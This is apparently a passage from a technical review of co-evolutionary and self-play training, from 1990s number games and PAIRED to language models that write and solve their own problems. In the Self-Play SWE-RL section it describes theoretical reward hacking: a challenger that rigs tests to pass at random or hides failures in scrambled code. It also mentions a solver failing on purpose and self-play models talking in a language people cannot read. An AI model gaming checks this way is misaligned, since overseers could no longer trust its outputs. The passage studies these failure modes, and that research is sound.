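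This is the most direct evidence that counterparts that learn are helpful, but most of the papers propose co-evolutionary methods, and researchers are less likely to publish a method that does worse than the same method with a frozen counterpart. The counterpart can also be a collaborator or a changing set of tasks, so the pooled result does not isolate the effect of opponents. The selection rules also do not require both versions to use the same amount of computation, and training a second learner usually takes more.

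The pooled learning curves are even weaker evidence. Zong and colleagues divided each run's improvement by the largest improvement it reached, and left out runs that never improved. A run that gained one point and a run that gained forty therefore both peak at 100%. The curves can show when runs that improved slow down, but not how often co-evolution fails.

### Winning every turn and getting worse

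Researchers working on co-evolution in the 1990s hoped for an *arms race*, in which each side's improvement forces the other to improve, but many runs made no progress. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, used three "number games" to study why. In these games, a player is a number or a few numbers. Higher numbers are better, so an observer can measure a player's quality directly, but the learning process uses only wins and losses.

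In one of these games, a player is a pair of numbers. When two players meet, they compare the number on which they are closest, and the higher one wins. For example, (11, 6) and (10, 10) differ by 1 on the first number and by 4 on the second, so they compare the first number and (11, 6) wins.

Suppose two learners, A and B, both start at (10, 10) and take turns. On its turn, a learner tries random changes and keeps the first one that beats the current opponent. In the invented run below, the last column gives the share of opponents that the learner's new pair of numbers would beat, out of all opponents with both numbers from 0 to 20.

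| Turn | Change | Opponent | Deciding number | Share of all opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: (10, 10) to (11, 6) | (10, 10) | first, 11 against 10 | 49% |
| 2 | B: (10, 10) to (8, 7) | (11, 6) | second, 7 against 6 | 47% |
| 3 | A: (11, 6) to (9, 4) | (8, 7) | first, 9 against 8 | 44% |
| 4 | B: (8, 7) to (6, 5) | (9, 4) | second, 5 against 4 | 40% |
| 5 | A: (9, 4) to (7, 2) | (6, 5) | first, 7 against 6 | 35% |
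| 6 | B: (6, 5) to (4, 3) | (7, 2) | second, 3 against 2 | 29% |

The first change breaks a draw, and each later one turns a defeat into a win. Each learner wins three of the six games, so their perceived performance stays at 50%. But both get worse, and the pair they started with would now beat either of them.

From the third turn on, each change lowers both of the learner's numbers by 2. Raising both by 2 would have earned the same win every time, so the outcome depends on which change comes up first, and random changes to a good design usually make it worse.

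In the same game, (11, 6) beats (10, 10), (8, 7) beats (11, 6), and (10, 10) beats (8, 7), so learners can also stall by *cycling*. The opponent pools described earlier are meant to prevent this. If A had needed to beat both B's old pair and B's current one on the third turn, it would have rejected (9, 4), which loses to (10, 10).

### Three other ways to stall

*Disengagement* happens when one side gets so far ahead that it always wins. In the simplest number game, each player is a single number and the higher number wins. If one population has numbers between 50 and 60 and the other between 20 and 30, everyone in the first population wins every game and everyone in the second loses. Selection then can't favor the better players in either population, so both drift at random. If most random changes are harmful, the stronger population gets worse until the two overlap again.

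Disengagement depends partly on the scoring rule. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) evolved simulated creatures that competed for a box, and scored each one by how much closer to the box it finished than its opponent, so a narrow loss scored better than a heavy one. Miconi never saw disengagement in these experiments. Another remedy is to reward the stronger side for winning less often.

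*Over-specialisation* happens when the current opponents test only some of the abilities that matter. Suppose the rule for pairs changes so that the number with the larger difference decides the game. If everyone's second number is close to 10 while the first numbers range from 20 to 30, the first number decides nearly every game, and the second can fall without causing losses. Eventually the best player might be (30, 4). A newcomer with (20, 25) would beat it on the second number, even though the newcomer's first number is as low as any in the population. Miconi found that simple strategies that exploited a single weakness often displaced more sophisticated and promising ones.

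In a *mediocre stable state*, both sides settle on poor strategies because no small change helps either side. This can happen to an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors players in the game with dynamite, the fourth move that beats the other three. If a player needs two separate changes to get dynamite, and a player with only the first change loses to everyone, the first change dies out before the second can arrive. The population then keeps playing rock, paper and scissors. Some researchers call this collusion, although the players do not need to cooperate or communicate.

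Supporters of co-evolution had expected it to avoid such dead ends, because a changing opponent changes which strategies are good. Miconi objects that constant adaptation keeps a population changing but does not determine the direction of change. Two populations can keep adapting to each other within a small region of poor strategies.

### What a 50% win rate leaves open

Disengagement is easy to detect because one side wins everything. The other three can all occur while each side wins about half its games. In the Elo model, two equally rated players each have an expected score of 50% against each other, whether both have climbed from 1500 to 1900, stayed at 1500, or fallen to 1100.

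Biologists face the same difficulty. In 1973, Leigh Van Valen found that within a group of organisms, the risk of extinction does not fall as a species ages. He suggested that species keep adapting but gain no lasting advantage, because their competitors, predators and prey adapt too. He named this the *Red Queen hypothesis*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Modern predators may be no better at catching their prey than their ancestors were, even if they would easily catch the prey their ancestors hunted.

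The rewards in hide-and-seek were similarly hard to interpret. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. Hill attributes ups and downs in the defenders' survival time to an arms race, but survival time also depends on the attacker, so cycling could produce the same pattern. The published curve is also an illustration rather than data from an actual run.

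### Plots against past opponents

Unlike animals, saved programs can compete against their rivals' ancestors. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller used this in 1995 to study simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run, they tested the best pursuer from each generation against the best evader from that generation and every earlier one. They plotted the results as a grid of shaded squares called a *CIAO plot* ("current individual versus ancestral opponents").

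If both sides improve steadily, each individual beats old opponents more easily than recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands. For instance, if a cycle lasts 40 generations, an individual from any generation does about equally well against opponents from 10, 50 and 90 generations earlier.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, looked for these patterns in 22 published plots:

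| Pattern | Likely cause | Published plots |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth change of shade | steady progress | 8 |
| Regular diagonal bands | regular cycling | 0 |
| Irregular lines and rectangles ("tartan") | irregular cycling or random drift | 10 |
| Almost uniform shade | no visible progress | 4 |

A tartan pattern appears when strategies stay the same for a while and then change abruptly. Suppose the best players in populations A and B both play rock from generation 50, until A's switches to paper at generation 55 and B's switches to scissors at generation 60. A's five generations of rock draw with B's ten, which produces a solid grey rectangle. Such rectangles appear whether selection or random mutation caused the switches. Cartlidge and Bullock show that random drift can produce the same tartan plots that some researchers had interpreted as evidence of cycling.

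They produced regular bands by evolving rock-paper-scissors players whose probabilities of choosing each move changed gradually. Two populations of 20 players went through a full cycle about every 40 generations. Even in this simple game, the bands were faint until the researchers blurred the image to remove small details. They recommend checking any such plot against a measure specific to the game. Here, they marked each generation in which A's best player chose paper, or B's best player chose rock, more than 66% of the time. The marks formed a regular sequence, which confirmed the cycle.

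In the invented number game, a plot of results against past opponents would have shown the decline. A's last pair, (7, 2), was selected against (6, 5) and beats it, but loses to all of B's other pairs.

### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi argues that much of the confusion about co-evolution comes from using "progress" for three different things. In each case, the new player is compared with its ancestor against the same set of opponents, but the set differs:

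- *Local progress* is improvement against the current opponents.
- *Historical progress* is improvement against every opponent met so far.
- *Global progress* is improvement against every possible opponent.

On the fifth turn of the number game, A changes from (9, 4) to (7, 2). This is local progress, because the new pair beats the current opponent and the old pair loses to it. There is no historical progress, because the old and new pairs each win once and lose twice against the three pairs B has used by then. A's original pair, (10, 10), would win twice and draw once against those three. Globally, A gets worse, because the old pair beats 44% of possible opponents and the new pair beats 35%.

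Natural selection produces only local progress. Designers can add historical progress by keeping past opponents and testing new players against them, but this does not guarantee global progress. Miconi describes an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano in which simulated predators and prey evolved together, facing only the current champion in one version and past champions as well in another. Players from the second version were better at beating their ancestors' opponents, but in some conditions they lost to players from the first.

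One possible reason is that each champion added to the archive makes up a smaller share of the opponents than the last, falling from a tenth for the tenth champion to a hundredth for the hundredth. Training therefore gradually comes to resemble a fixed task.

Progress also depends on how designers choose the best player. Sevan Ficici proved that if they choose the player with the best average score against known opponents, they can move further from the best player overall, even if they never discard an opponent. Meeting more opponents can change which player has the best average, so a former champion they had rejected may become champion again. Ficici also showed that this does not happen if they look for a Nash equilibrium instead. An equilibrium mixture that has been replaced never returns, provided that they keep every strategy and compare all of them. In a large game, comparing every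 strategy soon takes too much computation.

### Language models in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (2026), a study from Sakana AI and its collaborators, tests what happens when programs written by a language model face a growing history of opponents. The programs compete in Core War, a programming game from the 1980s in which short programs share computer memory and try to crash each other. They can overwrite an opponent's instructions, copy themselves elsewhere or move to avoid attack.

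In each round, the language model generates and modifies programs, and an evolutionary search selects those that do best against all the winners of earlier rounds. The winner joins the opponents for the next round. Earlier winners stay frozen, so this is self-play against a pool rather than co-evolution between separate learners.

To measure generality, the researchers tested the winners against human-written programs that the search had never used. Later winners generally did better against these programs than earlier ones did. This is stronger evidence of global progress than a plot of results against past opponents, because the search could not have adapted to the test programs. The test programs are still only a sample, and programs designed to exploit the winners might expose weaknesses that these do not.

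Programs from independent runs also became more alike in behaviour over the rounds, though not in code. The researchers compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar features. Each run had its own history of opponents, so the convergence suggests that Core War favours certain general strategies. The language model's tendencies may also have contributed, because the same model wrote the programs in every run.

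## Rewarding an opponent for teaching instead of winning

Some opponents set problems instead of playing a game. Hillis's parasites did this for sorting networks, and PopuLoRA's teachers do it for language models. The learner that sets the problems is the *challenger*, and the one that attempts them is the *solver*. Let p be the solver's success rate on a problem. If the solver's reward is p and the challenger's is 1 − p, their interests are exactly opposed, and the challenger does best by setting problems that the solver never solves.

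The solver learns nothing from a problem it always fails, because every attempt earns the same reward of zero. Such a problem may be impossible, like a maze with its goal walled in, or solvable but far beyond the solver's current ability. Hillis's parasites could set only solvable ones, because every list of numbers can be sorted. A reward that rules out impossible problems may still favour ones that are much too hard.

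PopuLoRA's teachers earn nothing when every attempt fails, but researchers have been changing the challenger's reward in other ways since the 1990s.

### Parasites that hold back

In 1997, Christopher Rosin proposed a "phantom parasite", which slightly lowers the score of any challenger that wins all its contests. A year later, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack added a second, "friendly" population of solvers and rewarded challengers for problems that were easy for the friendly solvers and hard for the ordinary ones.

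John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock followed in 2002 with *reduced virulence*, which takes its name from biology. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains later spread, because a rabbit that lives longer has more time to pass the virus on. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, gives the challenger's score as

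f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v², with v between 0.5 and 1

Here x is the challenger's win rate divided by that of the best challenger in its generation. The formula equals 1 − (1 − x/v)², so the score is highest when x equals v. The table assumes that the best challenger wins every contest, so x equals 1 − p.

| Solver's success rate | 1 − p | v = 1 | v = 0.75 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
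| 25% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With v = 1, challengers rank in the same order as under 1 − p. Cartlidge chose parents by small tournaments, in which only the order matters, so v = 1 has the same effect as the ordinary hostile reward. With v = 0.75, an unsolved problem still earns as much as an evenly matched one, and it earns nothing only when v = 0.5.

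Cartlidge first tested the rule in the simplest of the number games described earlier, but each player's number was now the count of ones in a string of 100 bits. He gave the challengers an advantage by making 90% of their mutations produce a one, compared with half of the solvers'. In a typical run with v = 1, the two populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. With v = 0.75, they stayed engaged throughout, and both ended up with more ones than mutation alone would have given them.

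Lowering v after the populations had disengaged did not help. Once every challenger wins every contest, they all have x = 1, so the formula gives them the same score whatever v is.

Holding back also weakens the pressure to improve. Cartlidge measured this by drawing opponents from the player's own population, which kept the contests close. After 600 generations, the players averaged 99.1 ones with v = 1, 94.8 with v = 0.75 and 75.1 with v = 0.5. He then let v rise when scores in the population varied and fall when they were uniform. One version averaged 99.2 ones in the same test and also largely prevented disengagement when the challengers had an advantage.

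Cartlidge's experiments with sorting networks include a control that Hillis left out, in which the test lists change at random instead of evolving. The networks had 45 comparisons and sorted 13 numbers, and Cartlidge ran each condition 30 times with populations of 25 to 225. When opponents could come from anywhere in the population, hostile evolving lists produced significantly better networks than random lists only once the population reached 100. Lists evolved with reduced virulence (v = 0.75 or v = 0.5) produced significantly better networks than either, especially in small populations. When opponents met only their neighbours on a grid, as in Hillis's work, reduced virulence kept its advantage at every population size. Adjusting v automatically did no better than keeping it fixed.

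These results cast some doubt on how much Hillis's networks gained from parasites being rewarded for beating them. But his population was hundreds of times larger, and disengagement becomes less likely as populations grow.

### Tasks that the challenger can do itself

A challenger that has to carry out its own task first cannot set an impossible one. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues used this idea in *asymmetric self-play*, which they published in 2018. One copy of an agent, Alice, does something in an environment, such as moving to a new place and switching off a light. The other, Bob, then has to repeat it or undo it. If Alice takes t(A) steps and Bob takes t(B), their rewards, apart from a scaling factor, are

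Alice: t(B) − t(A), or zero if Bob is faster
Bob: −t(B)

If Bob fails, t(B) is set to the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps. If Bob fails a task that took Alice 10 steps, she earns 70 − 10 = 60. If he fails one that took her 30 steps, she earns only 50 − 30 = 20. If he completes the 10-step task in 12 steps, she earns 12 − 10 = 2. Alice therefore earns the most by setting the quickest task that Bob cannot yet do.

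Whenever Bob is slower, the two rewards add up to −t(A). Alice and Bob have opposed interests in how long Bob takes, but a long task lowers both their rewards. The method's weakness is that Alice can only set tasks she has learned to do, in an environment that already exists.

### PAIRED and minimax regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, let the challenger build the environment. Their method, PAIRED, trains three learners. An adversary builds a level, such as a maze, and two agents attempt it separately. The *protagonist* is the agent the designers want to train, and the *antagonist* is on the adversary's side. The adversary earns

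regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

This stands in for the true regret on a level, which is the gap between the best possible reward there and the protagonist's reward. (This regret differs from that of the no-regret learners described earlier.) The adversary earns nothing from an impossible level, where both agents earn zero, or from a level that both solve equally well. It gains only when the antagonist outscores the protagonist. Ficici and Pollack's friendly solvers had served the same purpose in 1998.

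A bonus for speed also discourages needlessly hard levels. In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the goal in M steps, out of a maximum of T, received a reward of 1 − 0.9M/T. If T is 250 and the protagonist fails, the adversary receives 0.91 when the antagonist needs 25 steps, but only 0.64 when it needs 100. The best level for the adversary is therefore the easiest one that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot.

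If all three learners train on regret, PAIRED is still a zero-sum game, played between the protagonist and a team of the other two. The two sides now compete over the protagonist's regret instead of its score. Dennis and colleagues use the minimax theorem to prove that if the team plays a joint best response at equilibrium, the protagonist's policy is a *minimax regret* policy, one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible.

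They use this example to show how such a policy differs from one that maximises the worst score:

| | Score on level 1 | Score on level 2 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Training against a purely hostile adversary favours policy A, which never succeeds, because A's worst score is one point higher than B's. Minimax regret favours B. Training on random levels can also favour the wrong policy, by rewarding a high average. A policy that scores 100 on four levels and 0 on a fifth averages 80, so it beats one that scores 75 on all five, even if 75 counts as success and 0 does not.

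The theorem assumes that the adversary and antagonist coordinate, which separate learners may not manage. Suppose the adversary builds only empty rooms, and both agents have learned only to walk straight to the goal. If the adversary alone switches to mazes, both agents fail and it still gets no reward. The antagonist also gains nothing by learning to solve mazes while the adversary builds only empty rooms. No learner gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist cannot solve a maze. Without assuming coordination, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

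In the experiments, the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The agents could see only five squares by five. As PAIRED trained, its adversary built levels with longer and longer routes, and the protagonist learned to solve them. A purely hostile adversary did no better than random placement by this measure. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes that people had designed:

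| Training levels | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Hostile adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only five training runs with ten attempts each, so two very successful runs could account for the whole 40%. All the methods did well on simple scattered blocks, except for a weaker result for the hostile adversary with 50 blocks.

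In a second experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Limits on the adversary's strength relaxed over the first 300 rounds of training. Once the limits were gone, the hostile adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary left the task feasible.

An adversary that gets no reward for impossible levels may still not learn to build possible ones. In another version of the maze experiment, the adversary filled the grid square by square, and the agents learned to solve only routes of about 2 steps instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary built mostly impossible mazes, so neither it nor the agents had a reward to learn from. They also found that agents learned more complex behaviour from the ordinary maze reward than from regret, which was very noisy. With the maze reward, the game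 is no longer zero-sum, and the theorem does not cover it.

### Problems that the solver sometimes solves

Later methods dropped the second agent and estimated regret from the first agent's predictions. *Prioritised level replay* generates random levels and returns to those with high estimated regret, while ACCEL also makes small changes to those levels. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two common estimates identify useful levels.

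One estimate, "maximum Monte Carlo", takes the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level and subtracts the reward it predicts. Its accuracy depends on good predictions. Suppose a robot sees too little of its surroundings to tell levels apart, so it predicts 0.7 for all of them. A level it has mastered and a level it solves half the time both have a best reward of 1, so both get an estimate of 0.3. The other estimate, "positive value loss", averages the amounts by which results exceed the agent's predictions.

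Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The first estimate did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and it rose slightly with the agent's success rate. The second correlated weakly with how much the agent could still learn, but was so noisy that it also favoured levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers attribute both results to poor predictions.

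This criticism does not apply to minimax regret itself, since training on true regret worked well in the settings where Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it. They also did not analyse PAIRED's estimate of regret, which is the gap between two agents' returns.

They measured learning potential, or *learnability*, as p(1 − p), following earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. One argument for the formula is that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. If the best challenger wins every contest, p(1 − p) is also one quarter of the reduced virulence formula at v = 0.5.

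The table compares the rules when success earns 1 and failure earns 0:

| Problem | Solver's success rate | Best possible | 1 − p | True regret | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but far too hard for the solver | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half learned | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Guessing a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

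On any problem that a perfect solver would always solve, true regret equals 1 − p, so it is highest for problems that are far too hard. PAIRED can avoid these problems because its antagonist is also still learning. Learnability, p(1 − p), excludes them directly, but a challenger rewarded for it could ask the solver to guess coin flips forever and receive the maximum reward each time. Under true regret, the challenger would get no reward for coin flips, because no solver can guess them better than chance.

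PAIRED's practical estimate has the same weakness. To reduce noise, PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best reward over several attempts. If both agents succeed with probability p on each attempt and the antagonist gets two attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Subtracting p leaves p(1 − p). The adversary therefore earns a reward for coin guesses even though neither agent is better at them.

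Rutherford and colleagues' own method, *Sampling for Learnability*, has no challenger that could exploit the rule. At regular intervals it runs the current policy on thousands of random levels, 5,000 by default, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). Half of each training batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones. The selection adapts to the agent, but only the agent learns, so this is not co-evolution.

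For evaluation, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the ones on which each trained agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again, because an agent can do badly on a level by chance. Their method beat prioritised level replay, ACCEL and training on random levels in single-robot navigation, multi-robot navigation and two families of grid worlds. With several robots, the regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels.

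Testing thousands of levels takes extra computing time, which is small only in a fast simulator. In two of the four settings, Rutherford and colleagues gave their method fewer training updates so that its total computing time matched ACCEL's. The method also requires tasks where success and failure are clearly distinct, and it can only choose among levels that the random generator produces. Dennis and colleagues had used an adversary partly because randomly placed blocks hardly ever form a maze.

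Michael Beukman and colleagues described a further problem with minimax regret in a 2024 paper. Suppose two levels look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and there is time to try only one side. No policy can do well on both, so some regret always remains. An adversary that seeks the highest regret may keep choosing these levels even when the agent could still improve on others.

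Both approaches have continued since. The survey by Zong and colleagues cites work from 2025 that still selects situations where the agent performs worse than a stronger reference. It also lists several systems from 2025 and 2026 that generate tasks for tool-using language models and adjust the difficulty to the solver's success rate. This second approach has spread, but the work on these systems includes no comparison with regret under equal conditions.

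### POET's limits on difficulty

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, does not reward the challenger at all. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on terrain with hills, stumps and pits. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, describe its main steps:

1. The system makes random changes to existing terrains and rejects new ones that are too easy or too hard, based on a minimum and a maximum score for the walker.
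2. It pairs each accepted terrain with a copy of the walker from the parent terrain, and each walker then trains on its own terrain.
3. From time to time it tests every walker on every terrain. If a walker from elsewhere does better than the present one, a copy takes its place.

POET doesn't reward a terrain for defeating its walker, and it treats a terrain that barely passes the test the same as one in the middle of the range. A challenger rewarded with p(1 − p) would instead keep moving towards a success rate of one half. POET's terrain gets harder because random changes produce harder versions and because, as walkers improve, terrain that was once too hard becomes acceptable. The designer has to choose the limits by hand, and the system uses computation on terrains that it then rejects.

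Dennis and colleagues treated POET as a population of hostile adversaries and approximated it in their maze experiments with three adversaries and three agents. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on random levels. But this version rewarded adversaries more when the agents did worse, and it had no limits on difficulty to exclude impossible mazes. The result is therefore further evidence against purely hostile rewards but hardly any against POET.

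Score limits work less well in games where rewards are rare or misleading. Dharna and colleagues adapted POET to a simple dungeon game in which the agent has to carry a key to a door but also earns points for killing monsters, so it can score well without finishing the level. Their system, PINSKY, rejects a level as too easy if an agent acting at random can finish it, and as too hard if a planning program cannot. The planner looks ahead by simulating possible moves. It serves the same purpose as PAIRED's antagonist but does not learn. Because it has only 40 milliseconds per move, PINSKY may also reject some levels that can be finished.

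Moving agents between levels was as important as filtering the levels. In earlier experiments with POET and PINSKY, standard training from scratch failed on the hardest levels that the systems had produced and solved. Dharna and colleagues grouped PINSKY's levels by similarity and found that agents rarely moved from one group to another, but that these moves were crucial to PINSKY's success.

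## Language models that set their own problems

Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers makes language models better at mathematics and programming, but people usually have to collect the problems. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to write the problems as well as solve them. Most of this work copies or criticises two systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero.

### One round of Absolute Zero

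Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train a single model with two prompts, one for the challenger's role and one for the solver's. Every problem involves a short Python program, an input and an output. A round goes like this:

1. The challenger sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one. Suppose it writes a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, with the input [3, 4, 6].
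2. Python runs the program and returns 10. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives a different output on a second run.
3. The solver gets part of the problem and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict the output, or find an input that produces 10. (Any such input counts, so [10] is a correct answer.) In a third type of task it has to write the program itself, from a description and half of a set of examples.
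4. The solver makes several attempts, and Python checks each of them.
5. A single update changes the model's weights, using the rewards from both roles.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the challenger earns

1 − s, or zero if s is 0 or 1

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and either role earns −1 for a response in the wrong format. If two of eight attempts succeed, the challenger earns 0.75 and the solver averages −0.125. The update makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for the same role and type of task.

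Absolute Zero and PopuLoRA use the same rewards, and both games are general-sum because the two roles have opposed interests when at least one attempt succeeds, but both lose if every attempt fails. Unlike PopuLoRA, Absolute Zero is self-play, because it uses one set of weights for both roles.

### R-Zero and majority answers

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is co-evolutionary because it trains two separate models, both started from the same base model. The challenger writes questions in words. No program supplies the correct answers, so the solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct.

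Let m be the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. The challenger's main reward, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) writes it out, is

1 − 2 |m − ½|

The challenger also loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The solver earns a reward for giving the majority answer. The two models take turns training, each frozen while the other trains (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026). *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), a follow-up built on R-Zero's code, trains the challenger for 5 steps and then the solver for 10, because a single step hardly changes the solver's ability. The solver's accuracy drops sharply whenever a new set of questions arrives.

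This game is not zero-sum either, because both models can gain at once. If m rises from a quarter to a half, the challenger's reward rises from 0.5 to 1 and the solver's average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If m rises further to three quarters, the solver's average rises to 0.75 but the challenger's reward falls back to 0.5. Questions that produce scattered answers therefore give both models low rewards, but once most answers agree, further agreement raises the solver's reward and lowers the challenger's.

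The weakness of this method is that the solver's answers can agree and still be wrong. Suppose four of eight answers are "12" and the other four are all different. The challenger earns the maximum reward whether or not 12 is correct, and if it is wrong, the solver learns to repeat the mistake. *Beyond Uncertainty* adds a reward for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree.

### How much the models gained

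Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores before and after training, in percent.

| Base model | Programming | Mathematics | Gain in overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B parameters | 28.5 to 31.6 | 3.4 to 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 to 54.9 | 18.8 to 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 to 61.6 | 23.9 to 39.1 | 10.2 |
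| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 to 63.6 | 20.2 to 43.0 | 13.2 |

The largest gains are in mathematics, although every training problem was about code. The trained 7B coder model averaged 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best 7B model trained on problems people had collected.

Some of this gain may come from drawing out abilities the base models already had. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model rose from 39.8 to about 46.8 with Absolute Zero, while the version its maker instruction-tuned in the usual way scores 46.7. Reaching that level without human-written problems is an achievement, but it is not evidence of open-ended improvement. Some of the tests are also very small. The 7B coder model's gain of 13.3 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, amounts to four problems out of 30.

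Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. According to their project page, the larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

### A challenger with too much freedom

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied the same idea to real software. One model with 32 billion parameters both plants bugs and repairs them. As challenger, it breaks some code and then weakens the software's tests so that they no longer catch the bug. As solver, it receives the broken code along with the tests that the challenger removed, which show what the code should do. If the bug passes a series of validity checks, the challenger earns

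1 − 1.8s, or −0.8 if s is 0 or 1

This is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it favours the same difficulty. The formula appears to favour problems that the solver almost never solves, but with only eight attempts, such problems often go unsolved altogether. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Absolute Zero's reward averages

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 26%. (Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 20%.)

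A challenger that can produce that success rate at will gets the maximum reward whatever the solver does. Wei and colleagues call this the *dominant challenger* and describe several ways to build one. The simplest is to write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. If the rules require repeatable tests, the test can use a pseudo-random number computed from the text of the solution, so that the verdict varies between solutions but stays the same for any one of them. If the challenger cannot alter the tests, it can hide a random failure in the code and scramble the whole codebase so that the solver cannot find it. In each case the solver has nothing to learn. Wei and colleagues concede that the strategy is not strictly dominant, because the solver could lower the challenger's reward by failing on purpose, but the solver's own reward gives it no reason to do so.

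A *tunnel-vision challenger* needs less freedom. It uses only one type of problem, whose difficulty it can adjust. For example, it can set long multiplication and add digits as the solver improves. It can also chain unrelated problems and require the solver to get them all right. A solver that gets each problem right 80% of the time will get all six in a chain right 26% of the time. If it improves to 90% on each, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to 25%. The challenger's reward stays near its maximum while the solver practises the same narrow skill.

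A challenger in these games stops being useful if it optimises its reward thoroughly enough, whereas a chess program becomes harder to beat as it explores the game more thoroughly. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the challenger's optimisation. They suggest basing problems on large and varied real data, such as existing software or documents, and keeping the challenger close to its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the model continues to train on human language, because two programs can communicate in a language that people do not understand.

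Both strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues do not report that their challenger found either. They did see a milder version of the problem when they told the challenger only to plant bugs. It ended up making trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1. Training worked better when they told it to delete whole pieces of code or undo past improvements.

The full method raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It outperformed reinforcement learning on human-written issues throughout training. Training only on repairs of bugs saved from earlier self-play runs worked less well than continuing to generate new bugs. But replacing the challenger's difficulty reward with a simple reward for valid bugs made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate estimated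 from eight attempts is too noisy to be a useful training signal for the challenger.

### A target that moves after every update

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, trace the instability to the challenger's reward, which depends on a solver that is about to change. In their simplified model, a question has difficulty τ, the solver has ability φ, and the solver succeeds with probability

σ(φ − τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

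The challenger earns more the closer the solver's probability of answering correctly is to one half. After each challenger update, the solver's ability rises from φ to φ + η. Fan and colleagues prove that if nearly all the questions have a difficulty between these two values, any sufficiently small gradient step that raises the challenger's reward against the current solver lowers its reward against the updated solver.

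For example, let the solver's ability be 0 and the difficulty 0.5. The solver succeeds 38% of the time, so the challenger's gradient points toward easier questions, and the challenger lowers the difficulty to 0.4. Then the solver's ability rises to 1. The questions would have been too easy even at the old difficulty, with a 62% success rate, and the challenger's change raises that rate to 65%.

The theorem describes a delay, which the challenger can correct in the next round. The challenger's step still points in the right direction when the questions are above the improved solver's ability or below the current solver's. Fan and colleagues say that large learning rates do not cause the reversal, but the range of difficulties in which it happens is exactly as wide as the solver's step, so smaller solver updates make it rarer.

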